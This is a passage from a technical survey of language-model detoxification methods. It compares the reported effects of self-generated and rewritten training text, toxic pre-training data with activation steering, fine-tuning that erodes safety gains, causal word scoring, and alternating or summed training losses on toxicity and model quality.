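| Model's own text, generated without prompts | 38% | 11.22 |
| Model's own text, generated from the openings of its cleanest documents | 37% | 11.19 |
| Comments that people had labelled non-toxic | 61% | 11.51 |

The model's own filtered text owes much of its advantage over web text to its target distribution. Training on web text, even clean web text, moves the model towards the subjects and style of the people who wrote it. Training on the model's own filtered text moves it towards the original model restricted to acceptable output, which is also the limit of the attribute-driven target as β shrinks to 0, so reducing the next-token loss also serves the fine-tuning goal. Wang and colleagues similarly credit the text's coverage of the regions where the model's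 output is concentrated. Their second reason is that a model normally trains on human text but generates from its own earlier words, and training on its own output removes that mismatch.

Perplexity rose more with the model's own text than with web text. The sampling may be part of the cause. It drew each token only from the most probable ones, which together held 90% of the probability, so the generated text lacks many of the rare words found in human text. Average accuracy on nine other language tasks didn't fall. Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods during training of their largest model. After one pass, the model's own text gave much lower toxicity at the same perplexity.

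The comments in the last row made the model slightly more toxic. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the comments, despite their label, were much more toxic on average than the self-generated text. This fits the earlier point that training data put a lower limit on the rate of toxic output, however the developer labels the data.

Before treatment, models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters all had a toxicity probability of 57% to 59%, so toxicity depended on the shared training data and hardly at all on size. Treatment worked better on the smallest model than on the largest. Training on self-generated text lowered their toxicity probabilities to 30% and 43% respectively, and training on filtered web text lowered them to 37% and 49%. Increasing the number of passes from three to five lowered the largest model's toxicity probability to 39% but raised its perplexity from 7.9 to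 9.6. Doubling the amount of text instead lowered toxicity probability to 41%, with almost no further rise in perplexity.

The method still depends on the Perspective API, but its side effects were fairly even across groups. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity on Wikipedia sentences rose by 9% to 10% for both genders and all four ethnic groups, with the largest increase for Hispanic Americans. The test did not cover dialects.

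### Rewriting instead of removing

Jiang, Araújo and colleagues argue in *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) that developers are running short of public text and should repair unsuitable documents instead of discarding them. They frame this as an optimisation problem in which a language model rewrites each text x into a text y that passes a chosen test, such as being non-toxic, while staying as close to x as possible. They estimate that rewriting a corpus takes, at worst, about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it, though developers can reuse the rewritten corpus for later models.

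Shao and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind, called HSPD, and tested it on a collection of hate speech. They prompted a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to rewrite each text acceptably, and trained a smaller Qwen2.5 model on the hateful originals. The smaller model serves to detect toxic wording while the larger one writes. The method works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let p(w) and t(w) be the probabilities that the rewriting model and the toxic model give to a token w. The computer then repeats these steps for every token:

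1. Measure the distance δ between the two models' distributions and convert it into a strength between 0 and 1, α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).
2. Among the tokens that the toxic model finds more probable than the rewriting model does, select the k with the largest ln t(w) − ln p(w). Here k is α times the size of the vocabulary, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of half the vocabulary.
3. From the rewriting model's logit for each selected token, subtract α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit. Leave all other tokens alone.
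4. Convert the logits into probabilities and draw the next token.

If δ is 0.5, then α is about 0.29. A selected token with a toxic logit of 10 then has its logit lowered by 2.9, which, before rescaling, cuts its probability to about 6% of its previous value. If the models nearly agree and δ is 0.05, the same token keeps about 63% of its probability. Ordinary contrastive decoding changes the score of every token and rules out all those with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which can make a rewrite incoherent. The new rule's use of absolute logits is odd, because adding a constant to all of the toxic model's logits would change the penalty but not the model's probabilities.

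The pipeline draws 18 candidate rewrites of each text at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the best average score for low toxicity and similarity in meaning to the original. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 640 of the resulting texts with ordinary next-token training. They mainly compared these texts with the small detoxifying set that Lu and colleagues had generated by subtraction.

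| Model | Toxicity probability, untreated | After Lu and colleagues' text | After HSPD text | Perplexity of output, untreated → HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 |

The toxicity probability of a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B, also fell, from 0.55 to 0.20. Accuracy on MMLU dropped by one to four points across the models. Besides the higher perplexity, the output became more repetitive. For GPT-2 XL, the number of distinct word pairs relative to text length fell by about half.

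The contrastive step's contribution depends on the model. On GPT-2 XL, texts rewritten with the prompt alone lowered toxicity only to 0.48, while adding the contrastive step lowered it to 0.26. On the larger models, the prompt alone lowered toxicity to 0.25 for LLaMA2, 0.19 for OPT and 0.18 for Falcon, so most of the benefit for these models seems to come from asking for a polite rewrite. Ordinary contrastive decoding reached 0.15 on LLaMA2, slightly better than the new version, and with lower perplexity.

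The same classifier, Detoxify, helped choose the rewrites and later graded the models, so the scores may overstate how well the method works. Some published examples also show how hard it is to remove the harm while keeping the meaning. One rewrite replaced a slur for Jews with the ordinary word but kept the antisemitic claim that they are in control. Another turned an angry complaint about foreigners into a statement that they don't bother the writer, which is the opposite of the original. The experiment used 640 texts to correct finished models, so it doesn't show what pre-training on a rewritten corpus would do.

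Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite harmful web pages into about 100 billion tokens of explanation and discussion for pre-training. For example, a bare web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses. These texts train the model on acceptable ways to continue when such subjects and requests come up, whereas filtering leaves it with almost no training on them. With this data and several other measures, the success rate of harmful requests against their 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Because the measures were combined, this result doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

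### Adding toxic text to pre-training

Li and colleagues tested whether developers should remove toxic text at all. They pre-trained OLMo-1B models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two models trained for each share. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so the toxic text did not displace clean text.

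To detoxify the models, they mainly used inference-time intervention, also called steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. A linear classifier, or probe, is trained to distinguish toxic from harmless text using the activity of one attention head, a small component of the model. The probe's weights give a direction in the space of that activity. Steering shifts the activity of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes along these directions, away from toxicity, at a weak, medium or strong setting.

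The table compares a model trained on no 4chan text with one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. ToxiGen is a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups. Scores in both toxicity columns range from 0 to 100, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Pre-training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
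| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic data was clearly worse than the clean one. With steering, it was much less toxic on ToxiGen at a similar or lower loss. Its advantage was small on RealToxicityPrompts, where weak steering of the toxic-data model matched medium steering of the clean one at a slightly lower loss, but at the next level up the clean model was a little less toxic at nearly the same loss. Strong steering of the toxic-data model produced the lowest toxicity scores in the study, 2.6 and 7.1, but raised the loss to 3.23.

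Steering worked best when toxic text made up about 10% of the training data. With more toxic text, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on clean text. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment, since the 10% figure may apply only to small models and datasets.

They explain the benefit by how networks store concepts. A network has fewer dimensions than concepts to represent, so several concepts must share directions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as

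E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, shifting the model by one unit along its direction also moves it 0.8 units along some other concept's direction. At 0.3, the side effect is much smaller. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, the entanglement of rare features fell as their share of the training data grew. By analogy, a model that has seen very little toxic text may have no separate direction for toxicity, and steering it would damage other abilities.

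The evidence from language models is weaker. Toxicity probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the clean one, though it had more highly accurate heads. Better separation alone also doesn't explain why steering became less effective when the share of toxic data rose above 10%.

### Why the result may not carry over to fine-tuning

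Li and colleagues added toxic text only in pre-training and always followed it with a step that reduced toxicity. A developer who adds toxic text in the last round of training ends up with a more toxic model and no correction, as happened with GPT-2. Correcting the model afterwards might help, but only if the two rounds together worked better than the correction alone. Neither Gehman and colleagues nor Park and Rudzicz tried correcting their toxic copies of GPT-2.

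A 10% share also meant that the model trained on roughly two billion tokens of 4chan posts while it was first forming its representations. Fine-tuning sets are usually far smaller, and the model already represents toxicity in some way when fine-tuning begins.

The method of correction also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on example answers, a 10% share of toxic pre-training data lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts only from 28.0 to 25.8. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, the same share lowered it from 29.7 to 13.0. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap. A clear internal representation of toxicity may be more useful in direct preference optimisation because that method can push a model away from bad answers, while next-token training only pulls it towards good ones. A developer who plans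 only further next-token training therefore has little to gain from toxic pre-training data.

Whether removing text gives lasting protection also depends on what the developer wants to keep out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that resisted later attempts to teach them the subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites 6.9-billion-parameter models that resisted 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million tokens. For toxicity, *Deep Ignorance* cites studies in which filtered models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack with adversarial prompts than unfiltered ones. A plausible reason is that technical knowledge consists of many specific facts, while a model can assemble an insult from words it has to learn anyway.

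### What harmless fine-tuning does to earlier gains

Fine-tuning on clean data can undo a developer's earlier reduction in toxicity. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) took six small open models that their developers had trained to follow instructions, which had also made them less toxic. They trained each model for one pass on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Then they gave the models 2,400 prompts, many chosen for severe toxicity, and measured the share of replies that a hate-speech classifier flagged.

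| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B returned most of the way to their original rates, and Gemma-2B ended well above its original rate. The exception, Llama-2-7B, had started with the highest rate of the six and barely changed.

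The likely reason is that Dolly contains hardly any severely toxic prompts, so nothing in the training preserves the model's earlier tendency to avoid toxic replies, and training on other prompts changes parameters that this tendency depends on. Clean training did make GPT-2 less toxic, but GPT-2 started with a high rate of toxicity and trained on text selected for being exceptionally clean. The instruction-trained models started with a much lower rate, and Dolly contained no examples of how to respond to abuse.

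Maini and colleagues likewise found that harmless fine-tuning easily undid safety associations a model had learned only in fine-tuning, which is one reason they start in pre-training. The effect is also hard to predict from a developer's intentions. Hawkins and colleagues tested popular variants other developers had made from the same six models. A version of Llama-2-7B modified to remove its restrictions produced toxic replies to 10% of the prompts, while a version of Gemma-2-2B modified for a similar purpose did so for only 0.8%, close to the original model's 0.6%.

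## Alternating a toxicity penalty with ordinary training on clean text

A developer who selects or rewrites text still trains on a single loss. Madhavan and colleagues propose training on two for their Causally Fair Language (CFL) models, with next-token loss to keep the model fluent and an attribute loss to make it less toxic. The attribute loss needs toxic text, but next-token loss improves fluency by training the model to replicate text, so using it on toxic text would work against the goal of reducing toxicity. They therefore suggest alternating in small batches between the attribute loss on toxic text and next-token loss on non-toxic text.

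The toxic text serves only as prompts. The model continues each prompt about 25 times and the attribute loss scores the continuations, so training never rewards the model for predicting the prompt. Madhavan and colleagues took their prompts from about 20,000 toxic sentences in two collections of annotated comments. They argue that harmless prompts would teach the model little because it learns only when it produces something toxic. Their measurements support this. The 350-million-parameter version of Meta's open model OPT wrote no toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 67% of the non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, but for only 23% of the toxic ones. On average, about one of the 25 continuations was toxic after a non-toxic prompt, compared with between three and four after a toxic prompt.

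This division of labour also fills the gap that clean training text leaves, since such text contains hardly any abusive openings.

### Scoring words by replacing them

A toxicity classifier could supply the attribute loss directly. Madhavan and colleagues object that classifiers penalise the names of groups that often appear in abuse, and that running a large classifier on every sample slows training. They instead compute a score for each word in advance:

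1. Take a sentence that contains the word and score it with a classifier.
2. Mask the word and have a gap-filling language model propose likely replacements.
3. Score the new sentences and subtract their average from the original score.
4. Do this for every sentence in the dataset that contains the word, and average the differences.

If f(s) is the classifier's score for sentence s, and s′ is the same sentence with word t replaced, the score of the word is

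ATE(t) = average over all s containing t of [ f(s) − average of f(s′) ]

ATE stands for average treatment effect, which in causal inference is the average change an intervention produces. The intervention here is using this word instead of a likely alternative.

*CFL* gives the example of a sentence calling people of one gender stupid, which the Perspective API scores at 0.92 for toxicity. Replacing the gender term with another gender term gives 0.90, and replacing it with "many" gives 0.86. The average is 0.88, so the original term accounts for only 0.04 of the score. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" or "beautiful" gives 0.04 and 0.06, an average of 0.05, so "stupid" accounts for 0.87. A classifier that relied on how often words occur in toxic sentences could have attributed the toxicity to both words.

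For training, Madhavan and colleagues used three versions of HateBERT, a language model adapted to detecting abuse, one each for offensive, abusive and hateful text. They stored the word scores in three lookup tables, which took 45 minutes to compute on one graphics processor. Group names scored close to zero, with the highest of the three scores at 0.11 for "women", 0.07 for "Muslim" and 0.05 for "Black". Switching to another gap-filling model made little difference, changing the score by more than 0.2 for only 2% of tokens.

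A sentence's score is either the sum of its words' scores or their maximum. If the two effects in the example were full averages and the other words scored zero, the sum would be 0.91 and the maximum 0.87. The sum tends to grow with length, and words with negative scores can offset an insult. The maximum depends only on the worst word, so a second slur doesn't raise it unless that slur scores higher. Neither rule was consistently better in the experiments.

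Looking words up in a table makes scoring fast, but it ignores context. "Stupid" gets the same score in "don't call people stupid" as in an insult, and an insult made of harmless words gets almost no score. Averaging also underrates insults that usually appear together. If a sentence contains two of them, replacing one barely changes the classifier's score because the other remains. Group names get low scores for this reason.

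Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, prove an upper limit on the score of a group name, which is the average drop in toxicity when the name is replaced. They use a simple classifier that scores each word by the share of sentences containing it that are toxic, and each sentence by its highest-scoring word. They assume that every toxic sentence with the group name also contains a higher-scoring word, and that replacements are less toxic than the rest of the sentence. If a share a of the sentences with the name are toxic, replacing the name changes nothing in those sentences and lowers the score by at most a in the remaining 1 − a. The average effect is therefore at most a(1 − a), which never exceeds 0.25.

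The assumption about a worse word fails when the hostility is in the statement as a whole, as in "these people don't belong here". In tests on seven classifiers, the causal scores for four group terms all stayed below 0.25. For "gay", logistic regression's own estimate was 0.47 and the causal score was 0.17. But for "African", one neural network's own estimate was zero and the causal score was 0.16, so the method can also add bias. The tests did not cover language models trained with the scores.

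### From a score to a training step

Next-token loss is a smooth function of the model's probabilities, so we can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect it. This calculation doesn't work directly for a toxicity score on sampled text, because the score depends on which discrete words are drawn, and a small parameter change alters only their chances of being drawn. *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) gives this discreteness of language as the reason developers typically use reinforcement learning for objectives that score sampled text.

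The standard method follows from one identity. Let q(y) be the model's probability for continuation y and A(y) its score. The expected score is Σ q(y) A(y). The gradient of q(y) equals q(y) times the gradient of ln q(y), so the gradient of the expected score is

Σ q(y) A(y) ∇ ln q(y)

This is an average over the model's own samples, so 25 continuations are enough for an estimate. Suppose three of them score 0.9 and the other 22 score 0.1. Developers usually subtract the mean, here about 0.2, from each score to reduce noise. This gives the three toxic continuations a weight of +0.7 and the others −0.1. A step that lowers the expected score then makes the toxic continuations less probable and the others slightly more probable. If all 25 had the same score, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

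Madhavan and colleagues write that they fine-tune the model to minimise the losses from the word scores, but they do not name a gradient method. They could have used reinforcement learning. With the sum rule, each word has a fixed score, so they could also have directly differentiated the expected score of the next word, Σ q(w) ATE(w). Training on this expected score would make toxic words less likely at each position, but it would not teach the model to choose earlier words that lead away from an insult. The two methods could produce quite different models, so anyone who wants to reproduce the results needs to know which was used.

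### The football example with a penalty

The earlier example of the football forum shows why the next-token text needs to be clean. If 70% of the replies in the data are insulting, next-token loss alone is lowest when the model insults 70% of the time. Now add a penalty of λ times b, the model's probability of an insult:

L(b) = −0.7 ln b − 0.3 ln(1 − b) + λb

Setting the slope to zero gives λb² − (1 + λ)b + 0.7 = 0, and the smaller solution is the optimum.

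| Penalty λ | Model's share of insults at the optimum | Next-token loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 7% | 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 3.48 |

No penalty brings the share of insults to zero, because −0.7 ln b grows without limit as b shrinks. For large λ, the optimal share is close to 0.7/λ, so halving it requires doubling λ. The model in the example started at 10%, and any λ below about 6.7 leaves it producing more insults than before training.

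With clean text, the loss becomes −ln(1 − b) + λb. Both terms are lowest at b = 0, so the developer no longer has to choose λ to balance one against the other. Even imperfect filtering helps a great deal. If 5% of the supposedly clean replies are insulting, a penalty with λ = 10 lowers the optimal b from 5% to about 0.5%.

The penalty's slope with respect to the log-odds of an insult is λb(1 − b). When the model insults 10% of the time (b = 0.1), the slope is 0.09λ, but at 0.1% it is only about 0.001λ. The penalty therefore weakens as insults become rare, which is the mathematical reason for choosing prompts that provoke them.

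The penalty still conflicts somewhat with next-token training on clean text, because the model uses the same parameters for all contexts. A penalty that makes "stupid" unlikely after abusive prompts may also make it unlikely in a film review, which would raise the next-token loss on clean text. Alternating batches would then balance the effect of the penalty against that of the clean text.

### Results on OPT and GPT-2

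Madhavan and colleagues trained OPT and the smallest GPT-2 for 250,000 steps each, then sampled 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used the maximum rule for OPT and the sum for GPT-2. For their main results, they scored each prompt and its continuation as one text, but they also report scores for the continuation alone. The table gives toxicity probability before and after training.

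| Model | Text scored | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Prompt and continuation | 0.237 → 0.120 | 0.966 → 0.966 |
| OPT | Continuation only | 0.327 → 0.199 | 0.770 → 0.717 |
| GPT-2 | Prompt and continuation | 0.179 → 0.108 | 0.978 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 | Continuation only | 0.269 → 0.191 | 0.749 → 0.757 |

OPT improved slightly, though its figure of 0.966 doesn't show this. A prompt that already scores above 0.5 usually keeps the whole text above 0.5, however polite the continuation. Exceptions can occur when a prompt breaks off mid-word, as some in the benchmark do. In one success that Madhavan and colleagues present, the prompt ended in "butt" and the model completed the word as "buttress". They note that this is often impossible when the toxic word comes earlier in the prompt.

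The continuation-only scores are therefore the better measure of what the model learned. The share of OPT's continuations that were toxic fell from 3.5% to 1.5% after non-toxic prompts, but only from 13.8% to 10.3% after toxic ones. For GPT-2, it fell from 2.6% to 1.5% after non-toxic prompts and from 13.4% to 12.6% after toxic ones. Although the models were trained on toxic prompts, toxicity fell proportionally less after toxic prompts than after non-toxic ones. Madhavan and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that word scores miss much of what makes a reply to an abusive prompt abusive.

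The risk is also spread unevenly across prompts. If every toxic prompt had GPT-2's average risk of 13.4%, about 97% of them would have produced at least one toxic continuation, but only 75% did. Estimates of average rates that assume equal risk, such as those given earlier for the retrained copies of GPT-2, are therefore probably too low.

Madhavan and colleagues' comparison doesn't support their conclusion that CFL does significantly better than other methods on non-toxic prompts. They compare their own scores, which include the prompt, with figures that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020 for continuations alone, using an older version of the Perspective API. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability is 0.23 after further training on clean text and 0.108 for GPT-2 with CFL. But untreated GPT-2 scored 0.48 in the older study and 0.179 in the newer one, so most of CFL's lead existed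 before either method was applied. Relative to the untreated model in each study, training on clean text roughly halved the probability, while CFL lowered it by 40%, or by 29% for continuations alone. On toxic prompts, training on clean text lowered it by about a third, while CFL slightly raised GPT-2's continuation-only figure.

They also report that CFL harmed the prediction of sentences about protected groups less than the methods of Welbl and colleagues did. That fits the low word scores for group names. But the two teams started from different models, and we would also expect a treatment that changes a model less overall to do less damage.

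The results don't establish what effect alternating batches has. Madhavan and colleagues introduce alternation as something a developer "may wish" to do, but they mention only the attribute loss when describing their experiments, so it isn't clear whether the tested models were trained on any next-token batches. They give no ratio of attribute batches to next-token batches and no comparison with training on the attribute loss alone. Perplexity on ordinary web text worsened as training went on, and they chose a learning rate and stopping point that kept the loss of quality small.

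### Mixing pre-training text into reinforcement learning

OpenAI had combined the same two kinds of loss a year earlier in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how reinforcement learning made the model more useful to customers but worse on several standard language tests. To repair this, OpenAI added next-token training on text drawn at random from GPT-3's original training data. The training maximised

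E[ r(x, y) − β ln( q(y | x) / m(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ ln q(z) ]

Here y is a reply that the model q generates to prompt x, r is the score from a reward model trained on human rankings, and m is the model before reinforcement learning. The β term is the KL penalty from before. In the last term, z is a passage of pre-training text, so maximising that term is the same as minimising next-token loss on the passage.

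OpenAI added the two gradients before each update instead of alternating, and multiplied the next-token gradient by γ = 27.8. It used eight pre-training passages for every sampled reply, which doubled the training time. With only four passages per reply, the loss on pre-training text often rose during training.

Adding pre-training text mostly reversed the drop in scores. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, the largest GPT-3 scored 69.8 when given a few worked examples. Reinforcement learning alone lowered this to 52.0, and adding pre-training text restored it to 69.9. On DROP, a harder reading test that involves arithmetic, the corresponding scores were 35.3, 27.8 and 33.3. OpenAI also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Raising β to 100 times its usual value greatly reduced the reward and did not fully restore either score.

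The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes how, in Alibaba's first Qwen models, the KL penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not code and mathematics. Alibaba also mixed in pre-training text and found that too high a weight on it limited what the model learned from the reward, while too low a weight had little effect.

OpenAI's toxicity measurements are more directly relevant to the conflict with next-token loss, because its pre-training text was ordinary web text rather than clean text. The table gives the average toxicity score of the models' continuations of 5,000 prompts when the models were not instructed to be polite.

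| Parameters | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.228 | 0.213 | 0.228 |
| 6 billion | 0.229 | 0.214 | 0.227 |
| 175 billion | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |

Reinforcement learning lowered toxicity slightly at every model size, and adding web text raised toxicity back to about GPT-3's level. The theory predicts this pattern, but the differences are small, and the pattern disappears when the prompt asks for a respectful reply. OpenAI also had its human raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, so reducing toxicity wasn't the reward's main aim.

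*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a general form of this effect. In a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour, the optimum of next-token training gives the old behaviour exactly the same share as old text has in the data. Old text therefore preserves insults as well as reading skills, unless the developer filters it. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, old data doesn't move the optimum this way and only makes training on small batches more reliable.

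### Alternating the losses or adding them

InstructGPT's sum and CFL's alternation are closely related. Suppose each training step uses the attribute loss with probability w and next-token loss otherwise. The average step is then w times the attribute gradient plus 1 − w times the next-token gradient, which is the gradient of a weighted sum. The ratio w/(1 − w) corresponds to λ. In the football example, λ = 2 means using the attribute loss for two thirds of the steps, and λ = 10 means using it for 91%. With the insulting data, the attribute loss would need about 87% of the steps just to keep the model at its original 10%. The missing batch ratio in *CFL* is therefore as important as a missing λ. The match is exact only for plain gradient steps, and common optimisers that rescale each gradient by its recent size make it approximate.

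*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared random alternation between two losses with training on their weighted sum and training on one loss after the other. The losses were next-token prediction on example answers and direct preference optimisation, rather than a toxicity score. The paper tested each method on Llama 3 8B at three balances between the losses, with a different dataset for each loss. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to reference answers 86% to 88% of the time after alternation, 82% to 88% after training on the sum, and 57% to 66% after training in sequence. Accuracy on MMLU was between 72% and 76% throughout.

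Alternation therefore worked about as well as the sum and took much less computation. In tests on a smaller model, computing both losses at every step added over 50% to the running time. Fernando and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that random alternation approaches the optimum of the weighted sum as training continues, while training in sequence never does for some datasets.

The batches need to be small. Fernando and colleagues tried a variant that trains on whichever loss is further from its best value. Comparing the two losses at every step kept the model near a good compromise, but comparing them only every 1,000 steps made the model swing back and forth between them.

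In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied longer blocks in a setting closer to harmful fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B on safe answers, then fine-tuned it by alternating between blocks of a sentiment task with 10% harmful examples mixed in and blocks of the safe answers. Both types of block used a next-token loss. The harmful score is the share of replies to malicious requests that a moderation model flagged.

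| Steps per cycle on safe answers / on user data | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 34.0% |
| 900 / 100 | 37.3% |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0% |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4% |
| 0 / 1,000 | 51.6% |

Training on safe answers for half of the steps removed only about a third of the harm that the user data had done. On this task, the average harmful score was 43.3% when safe examples were mixed into the same batches as the user data and 46.1% when the two alternated. On a set of mathematics problems, mixing gave a slightly higher score than alternating. When the user data contained no harmful examples, alternating made almost no difference.

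Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results to drift, in which the parameters move towards the optimum of one loss and away from the other's during a long block. They add (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the current parameters, θ₀ is their values at the last switch between losses, and ρ sets how strongly θ is pulled back towards θ₀. This lowered the average harmful score from 46.1% to 39.6%, while accuracy on the sentiment task fell by less than half a percentage point.

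Alternating in small batches can also fail. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) describes alternating one step of reinforcement learning with one step of next-token training on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Training quickly collapsed, probably because the two objectives conflicted. Alternating worked when the next-token steps were less frequent and used only the hardest problems. Other teams add the two losses and adjust the weight of each during training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such method, which gives more weight to the next-token loss where the model is uncertain of the answer.

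For reasoning, however, training with one loss and then the other may work better than mixing them. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded a training reward of 30% in 500 steps with either of two methods that mix the losses. After next-token training on worked solutions, reinforcement learning started at about 60% and kept improving. This probably differs from Fernando and colleagues' result because worked solutions and a reward for correct answers push the model in the same direction, so the later stage builds on the earlier one. A toxicity penalty and subsequent ordinary fine-tuning can't be relied on to do the same. Hawkins and colleagues' results with Dolly suggest that the fine-tuning would undo much of the penalty's effect, even with harmless text.

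## Fine-tuning on toxic comments with a constraint added to the loss

Madhavan and colleagues proposed excluding toxic text from the next-token loss. In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) applied that loss to toxic text and added a penalty to counter its effect on the model's output. Their most direct test used Llama-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, and the Jigsaw toxic comments, which Dan and colleagues describe as a set of about 160,000 English comments with toxicity labels.

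The first model was trained with ordinary next-token loss on every token of a sentence that joined each comment and its label. The second received the comment in its prompt, and the loss was computed only on the classification answer. The third was trained with next-token loss on every token plus the penalty.

| Training on the Jigsaw comments | Recognising toxicity (ROC) | Average toxicity score of output |
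|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.315 |
| Next-token loss on comments and labels | 0.966 | 0.344 |
| Loss on the classification answers only | 0.972 | 0.314 |
| Next-token loss with the constraint | 0.959 | 0.288 |

The ROC figure is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the average Perspective API score of the model's continuations of prompts.

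All three trained models became much better at recognising toxicity, but only ordinary next-token training made the output more toxic, by 9%. The next-token and classification-only models trained on the same comments and differed mainly in which tokens counted towards the loss. This makes the comparison cleaner than in the GPT-2 experiments, where the toxic and clean models trained on different documents. When a training sentence contains a 50-token comment, only one or two tokens name the label, so nearly all of the next-token loss trains the model to predict what commenters write. Computing loss only on the answer, a form of loss masking, removes that training signal. The classification-only model was slightly better at recognising toxicity, so the loss on the comments made the output more toxic without improving classification. Developers can also mask individual harmful tokens in pre-training.

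Meng and colleagues argue that a model can't avoid toxic language unless it can recognise it, but their results suggest that recognition isn't enough. The classification-only model was the best at spotting toxicity, yet its output was as toxic as the original model's. A developer who only wants a classifier doesn't need the constraint, since masking is simpler and worked slightly better. The constraint is useful when the developer also wants less toxic output, or wants the model to learn more from the comments than their labels. Meng and colleagues didn't test the constraint combined with a loss on the answers alone, which might have done better on both measures.

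### From a judge of finished text to the next word

The method starts with a function C(x, y) that returns 1 if the output y is an acceptable response to the prompt x and 0 if it isn't. Any program that can label a finished text will work, because training uses only the labels. For prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, C used the Perspective API and rejected any text with a toxicity score above 0.1, rather than the usual 0.5. This threshold probably rejects a lot of harmless text, since 43% of documents in C4, the web corpus that Welbl and colleagues filtered, score above 0.1.

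The next ingredient is a set Q of acceptable distributions. A distribution over outputs belongs to Q if, for every prompt, an output drawn from it passes with a probability of at least δ. Meng and colleagues set δ = 1 in all their experiments, so no distribution in Q ever produces a failing text. They then look for the member of Q nearest to the current model p, meaning the q with the smallest KL(q‖p). To find it, remove all failing texts from the model's distribution and rescale the rest:

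q(y | x) = p(y | x) · C(x, y) / R(x)

Here R(x) is the share of the current model's outputs that pass. The divergence between the two distributions is −ln R(x), which is 0.11 for a model that passes 90% of the time and 2.3 for one that passes 10%. As β shrinks to 0, attribute-driven training approaches a target of the same form, except that it restricts the original model rather than the current one. Setting δ below 1 weakens the requirement. For example, with δ = 0.95, a model that fails 10% of the time would only have to halve its failures.

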